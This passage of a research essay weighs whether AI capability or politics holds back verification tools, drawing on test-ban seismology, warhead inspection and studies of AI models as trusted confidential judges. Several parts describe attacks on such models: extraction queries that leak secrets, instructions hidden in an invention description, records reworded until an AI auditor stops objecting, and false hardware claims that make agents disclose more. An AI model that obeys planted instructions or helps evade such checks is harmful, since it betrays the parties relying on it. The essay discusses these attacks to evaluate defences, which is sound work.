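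The two sides paused their testing for nearly three years while they talked, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA. Doubts about verification troubled the talks throughout, but so did domestic pressure to resume testing and each side's wish to look better than the other in public.

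A chronology in TIME shows how the positions on inspections changed.

| Date | American demand | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 inspections | 3 inspections |
| November 1961 | Inspections still required | None, because inspectors would be "NATO spies" |
| February 1963 | 7 inspections | Perhaps 2 or 3 |

The Soviet Union accepted inspections again soon after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when both governments were eager to ease tensions. The Arms Control Association dates the change to a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to President Kennedy that December.

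Better instruments help explain why the American demand fell. Suppose there are 100 suspicious tremors a year, one of them is a test, and an inspector who visits the right place always finds proof. Seven random inspections would catch the test 7% of the time, and three would catch it 3% of the time. If better seismometers identify 90 of the tremors as earthquakes, leaving 10, the chances rise to 70% and 30%. The three inspections the Soviets offered would therefore be much more likely to catch the test with the better seismometers than the seven the Americans demanded would be with the old ones. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, similarly argued in March 1963 that by asking for only seven inspections the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few.

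But governments could not use seismometers to decide whether a 30% chance of catching a test was enough. A government that feared a single secret test would probably want a higher chance, while one that feared a series of tests might be satisfied, because a country that tested once a year for five years would have an 83% chance of getting caught at least once. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements, points out that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, rather than numbers from technical experts. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

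The negotiators never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow. In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, which the Western powers had long favoured as an alternative to a complete ban. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an American organisation that records diplomats' recollections.

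The talks partly support both sides of the argument. Better seismology narrowed the gap from seventeen inspections to about four, but could not close it. Still, the treaty that governments signed matched their instruments quite closely, covering only the tests that each side could detect from a distance.

The right institutions may also have helped. James Goodby, who worked on the negotiations at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, cites them in a Hoover Institution essay as an example of what a small agency could do with direct access to the president and a mandate that cut across departments. Goodby is praising a former employer, but the example fits premise 4 of the bottleneck thesis, that money and effort can create institutions sooner.

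### Two decades of joint seismology

In 1976, on Sweden's proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how the world could monitor a complete test ban. Its members were mostly seismologists, from both sides of the Cold War. They had no treaty to work on. Console writes in *The GSE Story* that an early mandate covered practical matters, such as how seismic stations should exchange data with data centres and what it would cost to locate and identify tremors anywhere in the world.

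In its first technical test, in 1984, the group exchanged mainly summary measurements of each tremor. Later tests used full recordings of the ground's movement, and by 1995 the group was running a full-scale trial of a global system. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened in 1994, and governments finished the text in 1996. The group's work became the basis of the treaty's seismic network.

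*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019), a policy brief, credits a group of seismologists with keeping the idea of a complete ban on nuclear tests alive when there was "little or no political appetite" for one. The seismologists did not create the political support, which grew only after the Cold War ended. But if they had waited for it, negotiators would have had to write the monitoring rules without knowing whether a seismic network could work.

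The treaty has still not come into force. For that to happen, 44 named countries must ratify it, including the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999. Corden lists what worried people during the Senate's proceedings: whether American weapons would stay reliable without tests, whether anyone could verify the treaty effectively, what undetected cheating might do, and whether the treaty was good for national security.

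Monitoring has improved since then, but the Senate has not voted on the treaty again. Ploughshares' *Proliferation experts say technology in place to verify nuclear test ban compliance* reports that ten years after the vote, experts said new technology had made secret tests easier to detect. Supporters of the treaty also point to the system's performance when North Korea tested weapons in 2006 and 2009, according to the EastWest Institute's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*.

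This is the clearest case in which checking improved but agreement did not follow. It doesn't prove that the senators' doubts about verification were insincere, because answering one objection leaves the others in place. In the timing model, seismology was no longer the last input to arrive.

The network was useful anyway. It passed data to Japan for tsunami warnings in March 2011 and tracked radioactive gases from the Fukushima nuclear plant. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* suggests that governments consider separating the monitoring system from the treaty, so that the technical investment would survive the treaty's collapse. A funder who pays for verification equipment before an agreement exists might want to look for similar side benefits.

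### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Warheads are harder to verify than explosions. A country that promises to dismantle 100 warheads has to show that the objects it dismantles are real warheads. But the radiation measurements that would best prove this also reveal how the warhead is built, and no nuclear power will show that to a rival.

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons never went back into weapons, even while it was still in its secret shape. Their solution was an "information barrier", a sealed instrument that measures the radiation from a closed container, compares the result with agreed thresholds and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. It can check, for example, whether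 the container holds weapons-grade plutonium and whether there is more than an agreed minimum.

Engineers demonstrated prototypes, and the three parties drafted a model legal agreement. They ended the project in 2002, and neither country went on to put its secret plutonium under the system. Both countries had new presidents by then, and neither president made the project a priority. The equipment was also hard for both sides to trust. Its owner had to be sure that it leaked no secrets, while the inspector had to be sure that nobody had rigged the green light, and every measure that hid more from the inspector made rigging harder to rule out.

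A group at Princeton University later tried to avoid relying on secret electronics. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof. The inspector sends a beam of neutrons through an object, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. The pattern of counts would normally reveal the object's design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count.

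Suppose a real warhead lets through 300 neutrons at one point and 450 at another. The owner starts the first detector at 700 and the second at 550. If the object is real, every detector ends at 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets through 400 neutrons at the first point would leave that detector at 1,100. Neutron counts vary randomly, by about 32 either way for a count of 1,000. The owner therefore also varies the starting counts, so that the final variation is the same at every detector and reveals nothing about the design.

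The owner could try to cheat by choosing starting counts to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector also tests a reference warhead that both sides accept as real, and randomly decides which set of loaded detectors goes with which object. Half the time, a set prepared for the fake ends up on the real warhead and gives the wrong totals. After five rounds, the owner's chance of going undetected is about 3%.

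The Princeton team tested the idea in 2016 on blocks of steel and aluminium, and the detectors could tell different arrangements apart without revealing the layout. Conditions in a weapons plant would be very different. Inspectors would also need a reference warhead that they had good reason to think was real, perhaps one chosen at random from a deployed missile.

Governments have not adopted the method, partly because they have had no agreement that needs it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, let inspectors count warheads on missiles without looking inside the warheads, and it lapsed in February 2026. This case shows that a good answer to the secrecy problem was not enough to make governments agree to dismantle warheads. It doesn't show whether they would have used a finished instrument if they had agreed.

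### Why a better monitor can make agreement harder

Daley argues that politics matters more than instruments, and that improving the instruments can even reduce the chance of an agreement.

Daley imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of what their chips did. A joint body would compare these records with chip inventories and other monitoring, and could ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would use several of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. Daley assumes that both governments want to avoid surprises. If one of them expects a small lead in AI to become permanent, it has no reason to warn its rival, even if the agreement can be verified.

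Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other side's weaknesses. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work happen in the same place. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Like a silo, an AI data centre is a large industrial site, and it uses a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the army. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could also learn how fast the country can mobilise its chips and which sites do secret work.

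Better analysis makes violations easier to detect, but it can also reveal more of what the inspected side wants to keep secret. Software that finds a hidden training run in power records, satellite images and chip reports can use the same material to work out a company's research schedule. The inspected government also has to consider what its rival might learn from stored records using AI available five years later, so it offers less data.

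With less data, the other government is less certain that nobody is cheating. How much uncertainty to accept is again a political question, and here Daley relies on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Opponents of a complete test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was physically possible, but how well it would work depended on the geology, the construction and the other traces the tester would leave. Opponents assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating, while supporters of the ban stressed how hard cheating would be. In an AI agreement, opponents could use any remaining doubt to demand more access, which would strengthen the fear of spying and lead the inspected government to offer even less.

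Better monitoring could rule out an agreement that was previously possible, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose access is measured from 0 to 100, the inspecting government needs at least 60, and the inspected government will allow up to 70. They can agree on 65. Then better AI lets the inspectors manage with 50, but the inspected government, afraid of what the same AI could infer, now allows only 40. Although the inspectors need less access than before, no level is acceptable to both governments. If domestic opponents then raise the inspecting government's requirement from 50 to 65, the gap grows from 10 to 25.

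The outcome depends on which number moves further, and Daley does not measure this. In the test-ban talks, better seismology seems to have moved the numbers in the right direction. A distant seismometer can detect an explosion without revealing much else about the country, so the Americans needed fewer inspections and the Soviets had no new reason to fear them. Daley's loop is a danger mainly for instruments that collect far more than is needed to check compliance with the treaty, such as a log of a data centre's power use. A hash that the inspector can open only for a few random jobs reveals much less.

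Daley's main recommendation is therefore that monitoring be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on their promise to ignore the rest. The information barrier and the Princeton detectors are physical attempts at this, and an AI inspector that answers only agreed questions would be another attempt. Daley notes that recent research has measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

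He also proposes that a panel both sides trust should test possible cheating methods in advance, so that an opponent can't start a new technical controversy whenever agreement is close. The panel would have to work much faster than the seismologists did. He adds that checks need to work during training, because a report that arrives after somebody has trained and copied the model is too late to be a warning.

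If Daley is right, AI that is better at drawing conclusions from scraps of data might make governments less willing to be inspected, and so delay political consent. Premise 3 of the bottleneck thesis, that better AI leaves the hardware and the institutions unchanged, would then need a correction that neither camp has suggested. This is an argument for investing in tools that limit what a monitor can learn ahead of tools that only help it detect more.

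### The case for having the tools ready

The same history also gives reasons to build the instruments early. Seismologists' instruments were too weak to rule out explosions in underground cavities, which gave opponents of a test ban a real argument. Better instruments would not have silenced every opponent, but some of the people those opponents needed to persuade were presumably undecided.

A crisis can also create political will faster than engineers can build the instruments to check an agreement. Less than ten months passed between the Cuban missile crisis and the signing of the 1963 treaty. Nobody could have built a global seismic network in that time, so the governments banned only what they could already check, and went on to carry out more than a thousand underground tests. The seismology of 1996 might have allowed Kennedy and Khrushchev to agree on a complete ban. It might also have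 gone unused, because both countries' weapons designers wanted to keep testing and much of the public pressure was about radioactive fallout, which underground tests mostly avoid.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren make a related case for setting up communication channels before a crisis. The case for starting early is stronger for verification equipment, because it takes longer to build than a communication channel. Daley also wants joint testing to begin before governments settle their positions, so the disagreement with him is narrower than it looks.

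In a broader comparison, *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification arrangements of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100, based on features such as how much access inspectors get and whether inspections happen automatically. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. START I, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain such differences better than danger does. The two superpowers had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other, whereas agreements among many countries tend to have weaker checks.

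The scores come from a two-day research event, and the team chose each feature's weight. Missiles are also much easier to count than microbes, so the technology could explain part of the difference that the study attributes to politics. Above all, a list of signed agreements leaves out failed negotiations, so it can show that governments sometimes sign treaties they can hardly check, but not how often they failed to reach a treaty despite having good instruments. The test-ban and warhead cases are well known partly because they are dramatic, and nearly all of them involve the same two countries.

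For AI, even a simple check can lack an institution to carry it out. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools. One is a list of all the nuclear material at a site, and its AI equivalent would be a list of the chips and other equipment in a data centre. Any data-centre manager could write one, but Krawec rates it low in feasibility because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Krawec rates a public database of news, patents and chip shipments high, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

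### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China had made a small start on AI diplomacy under President Biden. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

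After a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments' statements, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

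Neither commitment includes any means of checking. The dialogue is for exchanging views, and the channel carries only what a government chooses to report. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026). The channel may still be useful. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, weeks before the test-ban treaty, had no means of verification either.

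Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions "other safeguards" but does not specify them. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the commitment will work.

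The promise would be very hard to check even with generous access. A software change that might take minutes could determine whether the same weapon needs an operator's approval to fire. A signed log could prove that somebody pressed a button, but not that the person had time to think about the target. Better instruments did not make this agreement possible, and the two leaders could make the promise partly because it exposed nothing to inspection.

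Stricter commitments seem unlikely soon. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing an AI system. Bessent had also put pre-release checks on the American agenda for the dialogue. Such a duty would give inspectors something to verify, such as whether a company had run a required safety test on the model it released.

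## Work in which AI does the coordinating or the building

Suppose an agreement requires companies to test every new AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A hash can prove which model a company tested, but not that its staff tried hard to find those abilities. To judge that, somebody has to read their notes and results, which are full of trade secrets. Tasks like this are the best reason to think limited AI capability is holding back some coordination tools. AI may also help people build the tools, although it can also find flaws in them.

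### A model in place of a trusted outsider

Secure computation exists because rivals often have no outsider they all trust with their data, but it only works if somebody can write the task as an exact calculation. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted outsider for tasks that nobody can write that way.

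The parties first agree on the model, its prompt, the data it may read and the answers it may give. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business protects its customers' data, and the business wants to keep its code secret. They agree on a prompt that asks whether the business stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. The model reads the code and the database, and can answer only yes or no. A multiparty computation could not do this, because no formula defines "endanger".

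Restricting answers to yes or no protects the business, because each answer reveals at most one bit of information. But 20 well-chosen questions can identify one possibility among about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so the parties also need to limit the number of questions. This arrangement would partly achieve Daley's "filterable" monitoring, in which the inspected side can verify what the inspectors learn.

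Shumailov and colleagues set three main conditions. The model must remember nothing from one use to the next, the parties must be able to control and check what goes in and out, and the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. In early 2025, they thought engineers could meet each condition only partly. In an extreme version, engineers would build an open model into a chip, X-ray the chip to compare it with its blueprint, and run it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A more practical version would use a trusted execution environment, with the weaknesses that attacks such as DDRop have exposed. Running the model on encrypted data would avoid those weaknesses but take thousands of times longer.

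The other drawback is that a model can be wrong. Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a puzzle with an exact answer. The model had to check whether the points of a network were coloured with three colours so that no two linked points matched. Over 1,000 random networks, it was right 35% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, and it recognised only 14% of the valid colourings. It did better when it wrote a program to check the colouring, which suggests leaving exact steps to ordinary code and using the model only where the task needs judgement. Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024, so the score is weak evidence about current models.

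### Keeping secrets out of the answers

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) present what they describe as the first working system of this kind. They ran three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on an NVIDIA H100 in its confidential mode. In one test, a model answered questions about a private document whose owner wanted to hide certain names, places and dates. An attacker who knew the defences wrote questions to extract those details.

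Secure hardware alone did not help, because the secrets leaked through the models' answers. The attacks succeeded every time against two of the three models and 57% of the time against the third. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist these attacks, which cut the success rate to between 11% and 18%. They also added another model to read every answer before release and rewrite any that revealed a secret. About 1% of answers then contained a secret word for word, and up to 3% revealed one if paraphrases and hints are counted.

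The protected models answered ordinary questions almost as well as before. The best one scored 0.80 out of 1, down from 0.81. Each answer took 10.5 to 11.8 seconds, up from two or three, and about 40 seconds if it needed rewriting.

A 3% leak rate may be fine for a hospital that answers a few questions from a partner, but it is much worse against a hostile government. If each question had an independent 3% chance of exposing a secret, 50 questions would have a 78% chance of exposing at least one. Duddu and He say they counted only the secrets their detection software had marked, so the true rate may be higher. Their evidence for confidentiality comes from tests, not from a mathematical proof.

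Searching a large archive is also slow, because the system reads every record in the same order each time. If the model opened only the relevant records, the machine's operator could learn something from which ones it chose. Each record takes two to three seconds, so 100,000 would take more than two days, and Duddu and He consider larger archives impractical. Several parties can share one reading, which lowers the cost for each.

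These results partly support the case for better AI, because the hardware was already on sale and the model's behaviour was the weak point. But Duddu and He fixed most of the problem with extra training and a checking step, using small models far from the best available. They expect the method to work with larger models but did not test any.

### Selling an invention without revealing it

An inventor who wants funding has to explain the invention, and an investor who has heard the explanation no longer needs to pay. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose a solution that combines AI agents with trusted hardware. (The name merges AI with NDA, a non-disclosure agreement.)

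Suppose an invention is worth $1 million with the investor's backing, but only $400,000 if the inventor develops it alone. A sale would go like this:

1. The inventor and the investor each check the machine's attestation report.
2. The inventor gives a full description to one AI agent. The investor gives another agent a spending limit, say $900,000.
3. Inside the protected area, the inventor's agent shows the whole invention to the investor's agent, which judges whether it works and what it is worth.
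4. The agents bargain over the price. Stephenson and colleagues assume that they split the gain from trade equally. The gain is $600,000, so the inventor gets $400,000 plus half of that, or $700,000.
5. If both agents accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

The investor's agent can delete an idea after seeing it, which no human negotiator can promise to do. It can also examine the whole idea, while a zero-knowledge proof only confirms particular claims about it. Stephenson and colleagues argue that buyers need to see the whole thing to know which questions to ask. In their example, an inventor could prove that a secret object lifts 10,000 pounds and uses very little fuel, and a buyer who expected a forklift might receive an elephant.

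They proved a theorem about this arrangement but did not build or test a system. If the agents serve their clients perfectly and the hardware is secure enough, the only stable outcome is that the inventor reveals everything and the investor buys. Both are then better off than they would be without the machine. In the example, each gains $300,000.

The arrangement can be worthwhile even if the agents are imperfect. Stephenson and colleagues let the investor's agent make random pricing errors, on a scale where the most valuable possible invention is worth 1. In one example, the investor still gained on average with errors of up to 0.4, and a spending limit raised that threshold to 0.6. The theory assumes that errors are random, but a dishonest inventor would try to push them in one direction, perhaps by hiding instructions to the investor's agent in the description.

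The hardware sets another limit. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among machines from different providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has a probability *p* of detection and the penalty is *C*, they consider a secret safe up to a value of

*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 50% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, one provider can be trusted with a secret worth $1 million, and a group of three with a secret worth $21 million. This assumes that a single detection exposes the whole group. An earlier line of the derivation instead uses the chance that every breach is detected, which would make larger groups less safe. The formula gives little assurance in a treaty, where the government that owns the machines may face no penalty that it fears.

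In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested whether AI agents would behave as the theory requires. Ten models played the inventor's agent for ten inventions, and another model scored how much they revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). None of the 2,000 runs used secure hardware. The researchers only described such hardware to the agents and simulated the results of the security check.

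| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No secure hardware | 0.30 |
| A claim that the hardware was secure | 0.45 |
| The same claim, and a passed security check | 0.47 |
| The same claim, and a failed security check | 0.09 |

All ten models became more cautious after a failed check. After a passed check, seven revealed more and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o fell by 0.53. On average, an unsupported claim in the prompt had about six times as much effect as a passed check, so a dishonest buyer could get models to reveal quite a lot just by lying.

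Bottazzi and Park had earlier let AI players negotiate under similar rules in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. They expected more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. The players apparently did not use the secrecy available to them.

Solving this problem may not require more capable AI. The newer GPT-5.2 hardly reacted to a passed check, which is better than GPT-4o's reaction, but Kimi K2.5, also a recent model, revealed a little less. Ordinary software could instead run the check and, only if the hardware passes, start the agent with instructions to speak freely. Researchers would have trouble confirming that this works on real secure hardware, because the hardware would hide the conversation from them too.

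### How reliable an AI judge would have to be

A model that leaks no secrets can still answer incorrectly. When Duddu and He's protected models answered questions from an archive of text passages, they scored between 0.62 and 0.67 out of 1 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones, and only slightly higher without the protection. These were small models, and correct answers worded differently score lower, so a leading model would probably do much better.

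But even 97% accuracy would be too low for much inspection work. Suppose an AI auditor examines 10,000 records, ten of which show a violation, and judges each record correctly 97% of the time. It would probably miss at most one violation, but it would also raise about 300 false alarms. People would have to investigate those alarms, and would see secrets the system was supposed to hide.

Asking several times would help if the errors are random. A majority vote of three independent judgements reduces the error rate from 3% to about 0.26%, which leaves 26 false alarms.

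A company that wants to cheat would look for errors that the model makes every time. Shumailov and colleagues note that full attestation usually requires an open model, since both sides have to know what is running. The company could download it and reword an incriminating record until the model stops objecting. Three votes from that model would then all be wrong. The parties could make this harder by drawing the model at random from an agreed list after the company has committed to its records, but the company could practise on every model on the list.

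The case against premise 2 of the bottleneck thesis is strongest here. Forethought's designers also thought that confidential monitoring needed very high reliability, and no new standard or budget will make a model harder to fool. Better AI might, although the company could also use better AI to write its records. An inspector has to resist deliberate deception, and ordinary test scores don't measure that ability.

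### ARIA's plan for protocols on demand

AI could also make the existing tools cheaper and quicker to set up. Britain's ARIA has put nearly £50 million into this idea. ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* rests on three trends: AI agents are becoming more capable, AI is acting more in the physical world, and advanced cryptography and trusted hardware are becoming practical. ARIA expects many agents, each representing a person or an organisation, rather than the single all-powerful AI that others imagine. The longer-term goal in ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* is for AI to generate a customised security protocol whenever two parties need one.

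*ARIA Scaling Trust*, a funding notice, lists four skills that such agents need: finding out what their clients require, negotiating, generating a protocol and verifying it. In the case of the three employers who wanted to know their combined payroll, an agent would first ask its employer what has to stay secret, then agree with the other agents on who runs the servers. It would then choose secret sharing, write the code and check that the other companies' code follows the agreement. People in Boston needed nearly two years for this kind of work.

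ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) allows several ways to build the agents. One kind picks from an approved list of protocols, so it is predictable but can't handle an unusual request. Another uses a theorem prover, software that constructs or checks mathematical proofs. A third learns from training, as most current AI does, and is probably the most flexible and the hardest to trust. ARIA wants the finished tools to work without expert users or regular human help. That would remove one obstacle, since a small clinic can't afford a cryptographer.

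This work has produced few results so far. ARIA funded some short exploratory projects between December 2025 and February 2026, and it also paid for Bottazzi and Park's experiment. The main test will be the Arena, a site in Britain where, ARIA says, AI agents will run small businesses that trade, operate machines and sell real products. Teams will compete for prizes worth several million pounds. ARIA first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. Until then, ARIA's claim that coordination can be developed separately from intelligence remains a working assumption.

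If that claim is right, it supports the sceptics' case as much as ARIA's. Coordination could then improve without smarter models, so the order in which general AI capabilities arrive would matter less. But somebody would still have to train agents to negotiate and to design protocols, which is the kind of targeted work on AI that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend.

### AI-written cryptography and the delays it leaves

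AI already writes some of the code for these tools. Duddu and He used Claude Code for selected parts of their system and then checked its work. In the America's DataHub project, AI drafted specialised code for multiparty computation, and cryptographers had to correct it. Neither project ran a controlled comparison, but experts still had to review the code in both, so AI had not removed the shortage of specialists.

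Formal proof could reduce the need for review. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it. An AI could produce a payroll program with a proof that the program computes the right total and hides each employer's shares. Someone would still have to check that the proof covers the right claim. For example, if only two employers took part, the program could meet its specification and still reveal a rival's payroll. A proof about the code also wouldn't protect against a flaw in the chip that runs it.

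Even if AI wrote perfect code, it would save only part of the time a coordination project takes. Suppose a project takes 24 months, with four for programming, six for explaining the tool and agreeing what it should do, and 14 for legal approval and signing up participants. If AI reduces the programming to almost nothing and halves the time spent explaining and agreeing, the project takes about 17 months, and better programming would not shorten it further.

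| Source of delay | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing, testing and proving code | Agreeing what the code should do |
| Law | Comparing rules and drafting contracts | A regulator's decision or a new statute |
| Purchasing | Explaining the tool and preparing bids | Finding a customer with a need and a budget |
| Chips | Design work, or mathematics that makes new chips unnecessary | Manufacture, delivery and installation |
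| Consent | Searching for terms that both sides might accept | Persuading both sides to accept them |

The largest potential saving is in the entry on chips. If AI can find more shortcuts like Longfellow, the proof method for the EU's digital wallet, this will help deployment much more than saving programming hours will. AI can't secure consent in the same way, because a government that doesn't want inspections won't change its mind when they become easier to program.

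### The PHP emergency

AI is also good at finding mistakes in software, including the software that coordination tools depend on. In October 2026 this led to an emergency involving PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites.

A developer noticed the first signs of one serious PHP flaw in 2024, without AI, according to David (2026) in *Check Your PHP Version*, but the repair stalled. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the bugs found that year did not seem exploitable, so nobody fixed them. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, also blames a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).

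In August 2026, researchers working with AI showed that attackers could use the flaw to take over a server. The PHP project then prepared fixes for this flaw and a related one. News of them leaked, so the project released the fixes early, on 21 October. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

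Each website's operator then had to install the update. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it was installed. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attacks became widespread soon after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Still, Whittaker concluded at the end of October that the world had largely avoided mass break-ins.

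*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project fixed seven more critical flaws in November, and that one of these fixes completed an October repair.

Both sides can use this case. The sceptics can point out that a person had spotted the problem in 2024, and that PHP had too few people and no quick way to make decisions. The other side can answer that almost nothing happened for two years until AI helped show how dangerous the flaw was, and that the repair then took less than three months. This fits the version of the timing model in which institutions wait for a demonstration before acting, so earlier capability leads them to act earlier too. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's point that AI found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI sells such AI, but as far as anyone knows, the dates support its claim.

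The number of reported flaws may now grow faster than the number of people who can deal with them. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. One of them has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. If a team can handle ten reports a month and AI raises the number it receives from eight to 15, the backlog grows by five a month and reaches 60 after a year. AI could help sort the reports and write repairs, but the team would need to trust it with the verdicts too. More money would also help, and the PHP Foundation (2026), in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, asks for support from the organisations that depend on PHP.

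Coordination tools would be harder to repair than websites. A website's owner can install an update in an afternoon, whereas AMD needed about four months to get from its first firmware for the Mior flaw to the planned complete update. If researchers found a serious flaw in the same chips every three months and each took four months to fix, there would always be at least one open flaw. An inspector who refuses reports from machines with known flaws would then have to refuse every report from machines with those chips. A government might also use AI to find a flaw in the inspection equipment and keep it secret.

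The same AI can search a device for flaws before anyone installs it. This should work best for equipment with little code, such as a sensor that only counts or a tap that only computes hashes. A server that runs a large AI model has far more places where a flaw could go unnoticed. Progress in finding flaws may therefore make simple verification devices safer but AI inspectors harder to trust.

### What would settle the dispute

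Researchers could test much of this disagreement directly, mostly by changing the AI while they keep the hardware and the rules the same.

| Test | Result that would favour deployment work | Result that would favour work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old disputes with known answers, judged by successive AI models in secure hardware | Existing models are accurate and hard to fool, but nobody adopts them | Only the newest models are good enough, and buyers commit once they see the results |
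| Bottazzi and Park's experiment with current models | A simple software check solves the problem | Agents use the secrecy properly only after better training |
| Similar data-sharing projects with and without AI design tools | AI saves programming time, but the projects finish no sooner | Projects with AI reach their first result months earlier |
| Flaws in trusted hardware, timed from discovery to installed repair | Repair times stay the same however quickly AI writes the fix | Repair times fall as AI improves |

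The comparison of data-sharing projects would be the most useful of these because it measures the date of first use, which the bottleneck thesis is about, but it would also be the slowest and most expensive. The Arena could provide earlier evidence if ARIA lets weaker and stronger models compete under the same rules. If the stronger models reach many more safe agreements, that would be evidence that AI capability is holding coordination tools back. But every team in the Arena will have chosen to take part, so even a clear result would not show whether AI can bring reluctant parties to an agreement.
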